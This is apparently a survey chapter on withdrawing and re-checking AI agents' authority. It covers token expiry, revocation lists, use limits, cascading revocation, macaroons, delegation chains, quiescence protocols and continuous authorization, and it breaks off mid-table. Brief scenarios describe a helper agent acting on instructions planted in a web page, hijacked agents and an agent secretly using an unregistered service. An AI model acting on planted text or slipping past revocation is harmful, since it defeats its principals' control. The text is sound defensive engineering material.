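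A verifier checks a token's expiry time against its own clock. If that clock runs two minutes slow, the verifier accepts every token for two minutes too long. The same happens if its operator allows a two-minute grace period to avoid refusing valid tokens. Two extra minutes add about 3% to a one-hour lifetime but 40% to a five-minute one, so an operator who shortens lifetimes also needs more accurate clocks.

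During an outage at the issuer, agents cannot renew their tokens. Verifiers must then either refuse expired tokens, which stops agents that are still authorized, or accept them, which lets agents keep using withdrawn authority. If verifiers refuse expired tokens and renewals are spread evenly over time, a five-minute outage stops all 10,000 agents when tokens last five minutes, but only about 830 when tokens last one hour. Renewing five-minute tokens halfway through their lifetime leaves each agent at least two and a half minutes of validity when an outage begins, but doubles the renewal load.

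The later version of the Andrew file system, a contemporary of V, allowed workstations to use outdated copies of files. Its server notified workstations of changes, but if it could not reach one, it let the change go ahead anyway. That workstation might then use old data until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Gray and Cheriton argued that a short lease would have worked better for Andrew. The case for refusing expired permissions is stronger than the case for refusing outdated files, because an attacker who knows that verifiers accept expired tokens during an outage has a reason to cause an outage. However, the order system could keep answering lookups during an outage while holding back refunds.

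### The dispute over revocation lists

Someone has to decide how recent the evidence for a refund must be, and cryptographers have debated who should make the same decision for digital certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that links a key to a name or a permission. Its issuer traditionally publishes a list, perhaps weekly, of the certificates it has revoked. In 1998 Rivest proposed doing without these lists in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*. He argued that the verifier should set the standard for recency because it suffers if it wrongly accepts a certificate. A badge reader at the door of a sensitive room may require proof of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly list cannot provide.

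Rivest wanted the holder to fetch a newly issued certificate and present it. The verifier then has nothing to look up and need not store anything about the holder between visits, which also makes the verifier harder to overload. He suggested that each certificate carry three dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate between the first two dates and expects it to remain good until the third, after which nobody should accept it. During the second, "probable" phase, a verifier with little at stake could accept the certificate, while a more careful verifier could send the holder back for a new one.

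A guaranteed phase is in effect an exposure window the issuer has agreed to in advance. The issuer can promise not to withdraw the manager's permission for five minutes, but someone could still hijack her agent in that time. Rivest dealt with stolen keys separately. The owner of a stolen key would use it to sign a "suicide note", and bureaus that collect these notes would issue certificates of health for all other keys. A certificate of health shows only that no one has reported a problem with the key, so the total exposure time still includes the time it takes to notice one.

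In *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001, first presented in 2000) replied that much of the criticism of revocation lists depended on the setting rather than on anything inherent in lists. They compared three settings and found that in some of them a list is the most efficient way to distribute revocations. They also disputed who bears the risk. Their example, as recounted in Li and Feigenbaum's *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, is a shopper who sends a card number to an impostor's website. The shopper's liability is limited, while the real merchant's reputation suffers.

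Li and Feigenbaum mostly side with Rivest on risk, because the verifier or its insurer bears the main loss from a single bad transaction and only the verifier can refuse it. On efficiency, they are closer to McDaniel and Rubin. Revocation lists work well where a few well-connected verifiers handle many certificate holders, as on a company's internal server, and badly where millions of browsers each check a few certificates. They add that no verifier can require fresher evidence than the interval between lists allows.

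By this reasoning, an order system that serves thousands of agents could sensibly download a status list, while a small courier-tracking service that sees a few agents a day would do better to ask each one for a new token. The argument about risk applies less well to agents. If a payment company accepts a refund request from a revoked agent, the merchant loses the money, although the payment company decides how recent the agent's status information must be. That is a good reason to let the principal set a stricter limit in the grant. Practice with web certificates is still changing. Huston (2026), in *Revocation*, took up the subject for the third time since 2020 because the industry's rule-making forum and Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate issuer, had again changed their approach.

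### Stale-safe authorization

Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008), in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, define "recent enough" precisely. They accept that distributed systems will always make some decisions on outdated information, and ask which of those decisions are unsafe. In their example, members of a group share encrypted documents. A trusted program on each member's machine decides what the member may open, using membership records it refreshes from time to time.

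Suppose the administrator removes a member just after a refresh. The program still treats that person as a member until the next refresh. Opening a document that was already available at the last refresh does limited harm, because the member could have read it then. Opening a document added afterwards is more serious, because the member never had any right to see it.

Krishnan and colleagues define two main properties. Weak stale-safety allows an action only if a refresh has confirmed that it was authorised, but the refresh may have come before the request. Strong stale-safety requires a refresh between the request and the action. Each property also has a timed version, which limits how old the confirmation may be. An order server that checks tokens locally can satisfy the weak property at best. If it adds a new tool, it should require a fresh check before an agent with an older token can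 use it. Checking every call with the issuer, without caching, comes close to the strong property.

The weak property is often adequate for reading, but Krishnan and colleagues consider it risky for changes, because other people may rely on a corrupted record or run planted code before anyone can undo the damage. A refund is a change, so it needs the strict property. Krishnan and colleagues wrote the properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that a program can search a design for violations. They also repaired an unsafe design by adding one comparison, between the time someone added a document and the time of the last refresh. Their analysis leaves out any delay before the administrator records that a person should lose access. In the worked example, most of the calls occur during that delay.

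An authorization decision may be unsafe even if each check behind it was accurate when made. *Enforcing Safety and Consistency Constraints in Policy-Based Authorization Systems* shows that the most intuitive notion of consistency sometimes fails to give basic safety, and proves guarantees for stricter notions. For example, a refund might require two credentials. A server could confirm the first at 9:00 and the second at 9:02, but the issuer revoked the first at 9:01 and created the second a few seconds later. Both checks succeed, even though the agent never held both permissions at once.

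### Limiting uses instead of time

The trusted program in Krishnan and colleagues' design refreshes after a set number of uses, because a machine working offline may have no clock the program can trust. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) applies the same method to AI agents because of their speed.

Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, treats every token as a cached copy of a permission and borrows from the theory of how processors keep their caches consistent. He compares four ways of ending an agent's access by the largest number of calls the agent can make after the issuer begins revocation. The agent makes v calls per unit of time.

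| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Most calls after revocation starts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | The issuer notifies every holder | v × network delay |
| Periodic check | A check at fixed intervals finds the revocation | v × (network delay + interval) |
| Expiry | The token runs out | v × lifetime |
| Use limit | The credential allows n calls and then needs renewal | n |

To prove the last bound, suppose the agent has made k calls on its current credential when the issuer revokes its permission. It can make at most n − k more calls before it must ask for a new credential, which the issuer will refuse. The agent therefore makes at most n calls after revocation. A faster agent uses up its calls sooner, but the bound does not depend on speed. The bound applies to each credential, so an agent holding ten of them could make up to 10n calls.

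At a steady pace, a use limit is equivalent to a short lifetime. An agent that makes two calls a second uses up a 50-use credential in 25 seconds, so a 25-second token would allow the same 50 calls after the issuer refuses renewal. With 10,000 such agents, the issuer would receive about 400 renewal requests a second under either limit. The two limits differ when an agent's pace changes. If an attacker pushes the agent to 200 calls a second, the 25-second token allows 5,000 calls, while the use-limited credential still allows 50. Under the use limit, the issuer would also receive four renewal requests a second from an agent that normally sends one every 25 seconds, which should raise an alarm.

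The comparison reverses for slow agents. An agent that makes one call a day could keep using a revoked 50-use credential for seven weeks, and a thief could save the 50 calls for a convenient moment. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold time-limited credentials. A credential that expires after a set time or a set number of uses, whichever comes first, would be safer than one with only one of those limits.

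His bound also covers only the calls made after revocation begins. Before then, a compromised agent can renew its 50-use credential without limit, so the number of calls it makes still depends on its speed. If it makes 100 calls a second and nobody notices for ten minutes, it makes 60,000 calls before the limit of 50 has any effect. To restrict those earlier calls, the cap has to apply to the grant, so that renewing the credential does not reset it. The manager might approve 500 refunds in total, and any beyond that would need the manager's approval again.

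### What the simulations add

Parakhin simulated three scenarios, with ten runs of each strategy. Time advances in abstract steps called ticks.

In the first comparison, a sales agent makes 100 calls per tick and the issuer revokes its permission at the start. The agent makes 6,000 unauthorised calls under a 60-tick lifetime, 2,400 with a check every 23 ticks, 500 under immediate invalidation with a 5-tick network delay, and 50 under a 50-use limit. Parakhin presents the exact match with his formulas as confirmation, but it confirms only the arithmetic, because the simulator follows the rules that the formulas describe. For example, 100 calls per tick for 60 ticks must total 6,000. The match for periodic checks is exact only because he calculates the bound with a network delay of 1 tick. The scenario's settings give a delay of 5 ticks, which would raise the bound to 2,800.

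The use limit's 120-fold advantage over expiry also results from the settings. With a limit of 500 uses, the agent would have made as many calls as under immediate invalidation.

The banking scenario is more informative because each agent acts in only about half of the ticks. A payment agent has passed authority down a three-level chain. Immediate invalidation allows the fewest unauthorised calls, 14.9 on average, compared with 29.9 for expiry, 32.3 for a limit of 60 uses, and 35.3 for periodic checks. Results vary most from run to run under the use limit, because some agents still have many unused calls when the revocation comes. The longest-lasting outdated credential survives for 37 ticks on average under the use limit and 20 under expiry. The timing favours expiry, since the revocation comes 100 ticks into a 120-tick lifetime. At the chain's rate of about 1.5 calls per tick, expiry would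 have allowed about 180 unauthorised calls if the revocation had come just after issue.

In the third scenario, the only one that includes detection, an agent suddenly speeds up, and an automatic monitor detects this within a few ticks and revokes its access. Periodic checks allow 10.8 calls, the use limit 16.0, immediate invalidation 108.0 and expiry 2,950.8. Parakhin derives from this a 184-fold advantage for use limits over expiry. But the tokens last 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasts 300, so no token could expire, and the 184-fold figure mostly reflects when the simulation stopped. He acknowledges that the ranking of the strategies changes from one scenario to the next. An operator would have to repeat the calculation with their own system's speeds and delays.

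### Who keeps the count, and what a call can do

In Parakhin's published algorithm, the simulated agent keeps its own count and asks for renewal when the count reaches zero. If an attacker controls the software that holds the counter, a hijacked agent need not do either. The proof therefore requires something outside the agent to keep the count, as the trusted program does in Krishnan and colleagues' design. For an AI agent, that means the verifier or an enforcement point that every call passes through.

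A single verifier can count uses easily, and MCP helps by making each token valid at only one server. But a large service may run as several copies, and if three copies each allow 50 uses, the agent gets 150. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that to share one limit, the system has to check what remains and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, or two agents may both take the last item. Each call then needs a request to a shared record, which removes much of the advantage over asking the issuer every time. An operator could instead divide the 50 uses among the copies, but the agent might then run out at one copy while another still had some left. Retries are also a problem. When a refund request gets no answer, the agent may not know whether the refund went through, and a system that lets it try again without counting another use may pay twice.

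A limit on the number of calls does not limit the harm they can do. Parakhin concedes that an attacker could choose the n most damaging calls. Fifty lookups might expose fifty addresses, while one call to an export tool could take the whole customer database. Revocation does not take back data the agent has already read. For refunds, a cap on the total amount paid would limit the loss more directly than a cap on the number of payments.

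An operator can also set n separately for each tool. Parakhin estimates that 2% of calls need a renewal when n is 50 and 10% when n is 10, so a low limit on a few dangerous tools adds little load if agents seldom use them. When n is 1, the issuer must approve every call. If that limit applied to every tool, 10,000 agents would send the issuer 20,000 requests a second, the same load as when tokens have no lifetime at all.

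## Formal analysis of withdrawing authority that has been passed on

A short lifetime or a use limit ends only one credential. The authority behind it may survive if the agent has already passed part of that authority to a helper or has received the same permission from someone else. Database researchers met both problems in the 1970s, when many users began to share tables and grant each other access.

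### Cascading revocation

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out the rules for granting and revoking access in System R, an experimental database at IBM. Whoever creates a table holds every right over it and can grant those rights to others, with or without the option to grant them further. Users can revoke only the grants they made. A revocation must leave the records as they would be if the grant had never happened, so it also removes any rights the recipient passed on because of that grant, a process called cascading revocation.

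Suppose the owner of an orders table lets manager A and finance director C read the table and pass that right on. A grants the right to agent B at time 10, and B grants it to helper D at time 20. When A later revokes B's right, the outcome depends on who else, if anyone, granted it to B.

| B's other source of the right | B after A revokes | D after A revokes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses the right | Loses the right |
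| C granted it at time 15 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| C granted it at time 30 | Keeps it | Loses it |
| D granted it back to B at time 25 | Loses it | Loses it |

If B granted D the right at time 20, and C granted it to B only at time 30, then B's grant to D depended on A's grant and would have failed without it. Revoking A's grant therefore removes D's right too, though B can now grant it again on C's authority. If B's only other source is D, their two rights support each other but no longer trace back to the owner. A system that checked only whether B had another source would leave both rights in place, so two colluding users could make themselves impossible to remove.

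System R gets these results without searching the whole graph by stamping each grant with a time. After a revocation, it finds the earliest right that B still holds, removes every grant B made before then, and repeats the process for each user who loses a right. In the circular case, B's earliest remaining right dates from time 25, so System R removes B's grant to D at time 20. D then no longer holds the right, so System R also removes D's grant to B.

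Ronald Fagin, also at IBM, corrected a flaw in this method in 1978. If a user made the same grant twice, System R kept only the earlier time. Suppose C grants B the right at time 30 and B repeats its grant to D at time 40. If A then revokes its grant to B, D should keep the right, because B already held it from C when it repeated the grant. But System R would cut D off, because it recorded only B's first grant to D, at time 20, before C's grant to B. Fagin's version records both grants, and he proved that it gives the correct result. An agent that grants its helper the same permission again for every task could often run into the original flaw.

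Alternative support also reduces A's control. If C granted B the right at time 15, A cannot remove D's right, even if A wanted D to see the orders only for A's own task. A also cannot predict the outcome of a revocation, because A cannot see the other grants B has received. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users attach a label to a grant. If B passes the right on under A's label, A's revocation removes D's right even though B still has the right from C. For an agent, the label could name the task.

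Revocation was not instant even when one database held every grant. System R checked a user's right to a table once per transaction and stored the answer until the transaction ended, so a revocation during a transaction did not affect work already under way in it.

### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

Cascading can remove too much. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give the example of an employee who moves to a new job. When the company withdraws the employee's old rights, the cascade also deletes every grant the employee properly made to colleagues and every grant those colleagues made in turn. Someone has to reissue them all, and programs that relied on them stop working. Bertino and colleagues propose a second kind of revocation that removes the recipient's rights but keeps the grants the recipient made. An operator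 who replaces a coordinating agent with a newer version might want this, so that the old agent's helpers can continue working.

They also propose an explicit denial that overrides any permission. If A only deletes B's right, C can grant it again without knowing why A removed it. A denial blocks B's existing permissions but keeps them on record, so after a false alarm the operator can lift the denial and restore them without rebuilding a chain of grants. The "suspended" value in a status list is also reversible.

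In 2001 Hagström and colleagues classified such choices along three dimensions, which together give eight kinds of revocation:

- Dominance decides whether A's revocation also overrides grants that B received from people whose own authority depends on A.
- Propagation decides whether the revocation stops at B or continues to D.
- Resilience decides whether it outlasts a later grant, as an explicit denial does.

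An operator dealing with a compromised agent would probably want the stronger option on all three. When an agent's task is over, ending the grants made for that task is enough. OAuth's revocation endpoint offers none of these choices, so each issuer makes them in its own way.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

System R could cascade revocations because one database stored every grant and decided every request. Macaroons and Biscuit, the two token formats that agents can narrow offline, are designed to work without a central record of grants or a central point of decision.

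A macaroon begins with an identifier and a tag, which the issuer computes from the identifier and a secret key. To add a restriction, such as "March orders only", the agent uses the current tag as a key to compute a new tag over the restriction. It then gives its helper the identifier, the restriction and the new tag, but keeps the old tag. The helper can add more restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove one, because that would require the old tag, which it cannot compute from the new one. The verifier has the secret key, so it can recompute the tags and compare the last one with the one it receives. Biscuit achieves much the same with public-key signatures, so its verifiers need no secret key.

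The issuer takes no part in this, so it does not know that the helper's token exists, who holds it or how many further tokens the helper has made. If the manager withdraws the first agent's grant, the issuer has no clear way to revoke the tokens that were derived from it. This is why South calls such revocation "largely unsolved".

The main difficulty is telling every verifier about a withdrawal, because nobody has a list of the verifiers where a passed-on token might turn up. A narrowed macaroon still carries the original identifier, so a verifier that has been told the manager has withdrawn the grant can refuse the helper as well. Ending only the helper's access is harder, because the issuer has no record of the helper's token to cancel. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* states that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible"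 if a service validates every part of a token offline.

### Lifetimes, parent checks and pushed events

Designers have three main ways to make a withdrawal reach the end of a chain.

| Remedy | Longest delay after the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetimes | One lifetime, if no token can outlive its parent | Frequent renewal |
| Checking every parent at each use | None for new requests, if verifiers do not cache answers | Slower requests, and one unreachable issuer can block work |
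| Pushed events | The delivery time, or no limit if the event gets lost | The sender has to know which verifiers to tell |

Short token lifetimes work even if nobody knows who is in the chain, but the delays can add up. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and an issuer stops renewing the first agent's token at noon, when the agent may still hold one that is good until 12:05. Just before 12:05, the agent exchanges that token at another issuer for a helper's token that lasts until 12:10, and the helper does the same for a third agent, whose token lasts until 12:15. A chain of d agents can keep going this way for d lifetimes. If no token may outlive its parent, the whole chain stops by 12:05. Macaroons enforce this rule automatically, because a holder can add an earlier expiry time but cannot remove the existing one. Where agents exchange tokens through several issuers, each issuer has to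 enforce the rule.

A verifier can instead check the whole chain when an agent uses a token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* illustrates this with a trip to Paris. The traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator lets a flight agent hold tickets worth up to $1,500. If the traveller then revokes the coordinator's grant, the booking service follows the flight agent's token back to the coordinator, finds the revocation and refuses the booking. It would have found nothing wrong if it had checked only the flight agent's token. Checking the whole chain lets the traveller stop the flight agent without knowing that it exists.

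Longer chains add delay and make it more likely that a lookup will fail. If a token depends on three grants and each lookup takes 50 milliseconds, a verifier that makes the lookups in turn adds 150 milliseconds to every request. If three separate issuers are each reachable 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent, all three are reachable at once only about 99.7% of the time. The booking service also needs each issuer's address and permission to query it, which is easier to arrange within one company than between unrelated companies.

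Pushed events, such as those in CAEP, avoid the lookups. South also points to OpenID Provider Commands, a protocol that lets an identity provider instruct a service to end an account's session. Both methods can be fast, but they assume that the sender can identify which services to contact, which may not be possible when tokens are narrowed offline. A verifier also cannot tell whether an event was lost or none was sent. Tokens therefore still need short lifetimes, so that a lost event leaves access open for minutes rather than indefinitely. A refund needs a fresh check anyway, so the verifier should check every parent at the same time.

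### Carrying warnings up and down a chain

Problems can also travel up a chain of agents. If a helper reads a web page with planted instructions and reports back, the agent above it may act on a corrupted answer even though nobody has tampered with that agent's own credentials. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) propose rules for passing security events both up and down the chain.

They calculate an agent's effective authority on a particular delegation chain as follows:

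effective authority = delegated authority ∩ what the branch's current mode allows ∩ what policy allows given the known security events

where ∩ means that an action must belong to all three sets. An event can therefore remove permissions or, on recovery, restore them, but it can never add one beyond the original grant. The credentials stay as they were throughout, so recovery does not require anyone to issue new ones, much as with the blocked permissions in Bertino and colleagues' design.

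Suppose a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, and C may read and write records. Each time C makes a request, a decision service outside the language model verifies C's identity and delegation chain and confirms that C's grant covers the action. It then checks the condition of any agents above C that the policy treats as relevant to that action, and the mode of this branch of the work (normal, restricted or "jail"). It allows the request only if every check passes.

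If a monitor reports that A has degraded, and the policy treats A as relevant to writing but not to reading, C can still read but can no longer write. The service also refuses the write if the record of A's condition is missing or too old. If C itself takes in malicious text, the branch can go into jail mode, which might leave C with access only to approved diagnostic files. Any of B's actions that depend on C's work must then be reassessed, while B's unrelated tasks continue. Jail mode restricts only permissions, so confining the program requires a separate sandbox.

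Khan and Syed derive these outcomes from the rules by hand and report no experiments. The hardest judgements fall outside the model, which needs something else to detect that A has degraded and somebody to decide which agents matter for which actions. If that person's rules are too broad, one warning stops legitimate work across the chain, and if they are too narrow, a poisoned result gets through. Refusing requests when a record is missing is the safer default, but it lets anyone who can delay the records halt the agents. Khan and Syed acknowledge that a general policy engine could apply similar restrictions if given the state of the chain. Their contribution is to specify which state to supply and which branch it should affect.

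### Work that no longer needs the token

All of these methods act when an agent makes a new request. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* starts from work that needs no new request. Suppose the customer-service agent has queued a refund job with a payment company, reserved the money for it, and obtained a separate credential for the helper that checks courier records. When the manager then shuts the agent down, the task service acknowledges the cancellation, the issuer revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits.

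The refund can still go out even if all three reports are accurate. The queue accepted the job before the shutdown, and a worker at the payment company can turn the reservation into a payment without checking the token again. The helper's credential may also still work. Deleting everything the agent set up would be too broad, because the helper may also be checking couriers for the warehouse under a grant from the warehouse's manager. But leaving the helper alone could let it finish the customer-service work under authority that no longer exists.

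Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that a root grant, the original permission at the top of a chain, can no longer cause anything new. The protocol begins with a cut, in which a central ledger retires the manager's grant by advancing its version number, or authority epoch. In the same transaction, the ledger freezes a list of the services and channels that work under the grant could reach, and of the messages between services that this work had already triggered. After the cut, no issuer may create, extend or pass on authority under the old grant. The cut alone does not stop the queued refund, because the payment company has not yet changed anything.

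The next step is to find the work that depends on the retired grant. For each job, credential, timer or reservation, the records list every combination of grants that would authorise it and the combination it uses. If either manager's grant is enough for the helper, it can continue by switching to the warehouse's grant, but if it needs both, it has to stop. The switch must happen in a single step after a fresh authorisation decision, and the remaining work must stay the same. Changing a label in the records is not enough. This is the database problem of alternative support again, but here the system must always record which source each piece of work relies on, whereas Griffiths and Wade made labels optional.

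Each provider then installs a barrier at the point where it commits to an action. The payment company checks that the cut is genuine and writes the barrier into its own log. If it accepted the refund before the barrier, the refund stands and the company issues a receipt. The company refuses the refund if it comes up for acceptance after the barrier. Companies do not need to synchronise their clocks, because each provider compares requests only with its own barrier. The time between the cut and a provider's barrier remains an exposure window. The protocol accounts for everything the provider accepts in that window but does not limit its length.

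Messages in transit must be tracked separately. The order system might send a refund job and truthfully report that it has nothing outstanding, while the payment company truthfully reports an empty queue just before the job arrives. Every transfer therefore has a unique identifier, and each transfer on the frozen list must end in exactly one of three ways: the destination accepts it as work it will account for, refuses it at a barrier, or lets it expire under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

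A separate verifier combines the providers' signed reports and returns one of three verdicts:

- "Quiescent" means that every listed provider has a barrier, that every transfer and every piece of dependent work is accounted for, and that the old grant can cause no new protected action.
- "Not quiescent" means that the evidence identifies something still live, such as an open job or an undelivered message.
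- "Indeterminate" means that nothing is known to be live, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

Waiting never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict does not mean that every process has stopped, since the helper may still be working for the warehouse. It also does not reverse a refund that the payment company accepted before its barrier.

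### Proofs, tests and providers that reveal nothing

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent", given nine demanding assumptions. The frozen list has to cover every service that work under the grant could reach, and every protected action has to pass through a barrier. An operator most needs the verdict when an agent is compromised, which is also when the list is most likely to be incomplete. If the agent secretly opened an account at an unregistered service, the proof does not cover what happens there.

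They also built the protocol in software and ran it on 17 test cases with outcomes specified in advance. In the central cases, which isolate the effect of the barrier, a worker process schedules an action, acknowledges an order to cancel it, and then attempts it anyway.

| What the controller did | Cases | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled it and made the cut, with no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
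| Cancelled it, made the cut and installed the barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Made the cut and installed the barrier, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Made the cut and installed the barrier while another process still held the old records | 1 | Refused |

The remaining cases include a message still in transit, a missing barrier, and shared work that moves to an independent grant. All 17 outcomes matched the specification, and a checker with separate code agreed on every one. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that a mismatch would not reveal the change, and the checker still rejected all 44 alterations.

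These results are good evidence that the software follows its own rules. They are little evidence of how it would perform in deployment, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and the expected outcomes themselves, and the tests contacted no live provider. The "effects" were harmless records in a local ledger, and names such as MCP only labelled types of endpoint. The tests also did not measure how long a real payment company would take to install a barrier, which would determine how long the exposure window lasts after the cut.

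A real provider might not supply the evidence. Suppose a payment company offers no way to list outstanding work and no barrier. It might have nothing left to do for the agent, or it might hold a single delayed refund, and an outside verifier would observe the same thing in both cases. A verifier that answers "quiescent" is wrong if the refund exists, and one that never gives that answer withholds a correct answer if no work remains. Zhu and Wang use this argument to prove that no verifier could solve the problem, so the verdict for such a provider stays "indeterminate" however often the operator checks. The operator can avoid this only by getting the list or barrier from the provider, preferably before connecting an agent to it.

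## Models for re-evaluating authority when a tool or dependency changes

The methods described so far start when somebody decides to end a grant. When a tool changes, there may be no such decision. Suppose the courier-tracking company releases a new version of its tool. The manager still wants her agent to work through the backlog, the agent's token is genuine, and nobody has edited a policy. But the shop let the agent pay refunds partly because its security team had tested the old version of the tool, and nobody has tested the new one. The system now has to determine how much of the agent's authority is still justified, preferably without stopping the agent every time a tool or dependency changes.

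### Authorization as a continuing decision

Traditional access control makes one decision, when a request arrives. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) generalised this to usage control, in which checks continue for as long as the access does. The model uses three kinds of rule. Authorizations compare attributes of the user and the resource, such as a spending limit. Obligations are actions the user must take, such as accepting a licence. Conditions concern the environment, such as the time of day. The access itself can also change attributes. For example, each refund an agent issues might reduce its remaining budget, so that the tenth refund fails a check that the ninth passed.

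OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, describes what can go wrong without such continuing decisions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) recounts a case that OWASP calls workflow authorization drift, in which a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase workflow. Somebody then lowers the user's spending limit, but the workflow continues with the earlier token. OWASP recommends checking authorisation again for each action and limiting permissions to one task and a set time.

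Authorising each action afresh would catch the lower spending limit, because the verifier can look up the limit. It would miss the courier tool's update unless somebody had already written a rule about the tool's version. Shajari therefore proposes that the system also record why the agent has its authority, so that a change to one of those reasons prompts a review.

### From a changed tool to new permissions

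In this model, the principal sets the maximum authority an agent can have, and a separate policy determines how much of that authority the agent may use at any moment. The policy depends on claims about the agent and its surroundings, and the claims depend on evidence such as test results and security scans. A dependency graph records which evidence depends on which tools, and which claims and permissions depend on that evidence.

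Suppose the manager's ceiling for the refund agent is $200 per refund. The shop's policy lets the agent pay up to $100 without asking anyone, provided there is support for the claim that the courier data are reliable. Otherwise the agent may only propose refunds for a person to approve. The only support is the security team's test of version 4 of the tool. When the courier company releases version 5, the model works as follows:

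1. A monitor reports the new version.
2. The system follows the graph from the tool to the evidence that relied on it, and finds the test.
3. It checks whether the test is still valid, meaning authentic and unexpired. It is.
4. It checks separately whether the test applies to the current situation. It does not, because it covered only version 4.
5. It works out which claims still have support. The claim about courier data no longer does.
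6. It applies the policy and keeps the result under the ceiling. The agent may still look up orders and propose refunds, but it may not pay them.
7. It compares the new effective authority with the old. Because the two differ, it advances the authority epoch by one.
8. From then on, the enforcement point refuses any action approved under the old epoch.

If a second test had already covered version 5, the claim would still have been supported. Effective authority and the epoch would then have stayed the same, and work already approved could have continued.

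Shajari writes the derivation as a function:

effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, eligible evidence, supported claims, policy)

where evidence is eligible only if it is both valid and applicable, and the result can never exceed the ceiling. Some changes act on this function directly. When somebody lowers a spending limit, as in OWASP's case, the policy changes and the system derives authority again without reviewing any evidence.

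The distinction between validity and applicability is the most useful part of the model. A system that recorded only an expiry date would rely on the test of version 4 until that date, even if the courier company released a new version before then. A system that instead deleted the test result on Tuesday would have to repeat the test if the company went back to version 4 on Wednesday. The distinction also covers changes to the agent itself. If an agent rewrites its own memory or instructions, an evaluation of its earlier form is still valid but may not apply to the new one.

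Someone still has to decide what each test covers, and the model cannot check that decision. If the security team declares that its test covers only version 4.0.1, every minor patch will stop refunds, but if it includes all future versions, the test result will be accepted for code that nobody has examined.

### The order approved at epoch 41

Shajari illustrates the last two steps with a trading agent. The agent gets approval for an order at epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before a worker process submits it, the system lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, and the epoch advances to 42. If the worker treats everything in the queue as approved, it submits the order anyway, but if it compares epochs, it refuses the order. If the policy allows another attempt, the order has to go through the whole authorization process again at epoch 42, where it may pass if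 it fits the lower limit.

In this example, nobody edited a policy or withdrew a permission. A system that sends revocations only after one of those events would have sent none, and the worker would have had no reason to stop the order.

The epoch shows that authority has changed but not whether it increased or decreased. If the new evidence had raised the trading limit, the worker would still have refused the order. This causes some unnecessary work, but the worker only has to compare two numbers, not understand the evidence. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, advancing the epoch retires a whole grant, while here the grant continues with different limits.

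An approval can also become outdated while the agent's general authority stays the same. Suppose an agent is allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer clears an $8,000 order and then withdraws the clearance. The limit is still $10,000, so the epoch does not advance. Shajari proposes a second, optional version number for supporting conditions like this clearance, but has not yet built it.

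Comparing epochs also leaves a short gap in which authority may change after the worker's check but before the broker accepts the order. The broker can close this gap by comparing the epoch and accepting the order in a single step.

### Tests with a simulated broker

Shajari added the model to an open-source trading program, connected it to a simulated broker and ran six scenarios.

| What happened | Result |
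|---|---|
| The agent requested a permitted share order, an options trade and a type of trade nobody had listed | The share order went through and the system refused the other two |
| A less thoroughly assessed model replaced the agent's model | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market entered conditions that the evidence did not cover, then returned to normal | Live trading stopped and the order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, then both recovered |
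| Two policies faced the same loss of evidence | One stopped live trading and set a $1,000 limit, and the other allowed live trading up to $5,000 |
| The colour theme of a dashboard changed | Authority and epoch stayed the same, and an earlier approval still worked |
| The agent's authority shrank after an action had been approved | The gateway refused the action and never called the broker |

In the market scenario, the agent's model, instructions, tools and credentials did not change. The epoch went from 1 to 2 when conditions worsened and to 3 when they recovered. An order approved at epoch 1 would therefore have stayed blocked after the recovery, even if the agent had regained the same limits. That seems right for trading, since prices may have moved a long way in the meantime.

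The model can show that the reasons for a permission have gone, but a person has to decide in advance what should follow. In the scenario with two policies, both organisations started from the same facts, including the lack of support for the claim that autonomous trading was safe. One chose to stop live trading and the other to continue with smaller orders.

These results come from one trading prototype. Shajari, who has also applied for patents in this area, designed both the model and the tests, so the tests mainly confirm that the program follows its own rules. None of the tests included the queue from the example, and the last one presented the outdated approval directly to the gateway. Deriving authority again took about 3.6 microseconds, but that measurement used a separate security-operations setup and excluded network calls and evidence gathering.

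Shajari also did not compare the dependency graph with a well-built conventional system, in which developers write down which permissions each kind of change should affect, but acknowledges that this comparison is needed. A shop whose agent has five tools might do just as well with a rule that suspends refunds whenever the courier tool changes. The dependency graph is more likely to be worth maintaining when many agents share many tools and the same test supports dozens of permissions.

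### Whether the grant should survive

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that re-deriving authority skips an earlier decision about whether the old grant should continue at all. In their model, a grant sets two limits when the user issues it. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the grant may survive. The effect ceiling is the most the grant can ever allow, and only a new grant from the user can raise it.

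| | Proposed authority fits under the ceiling | Proposed authority exceeds the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope permits the change | The agent continues | The system cuts the authority back to the ceiling |
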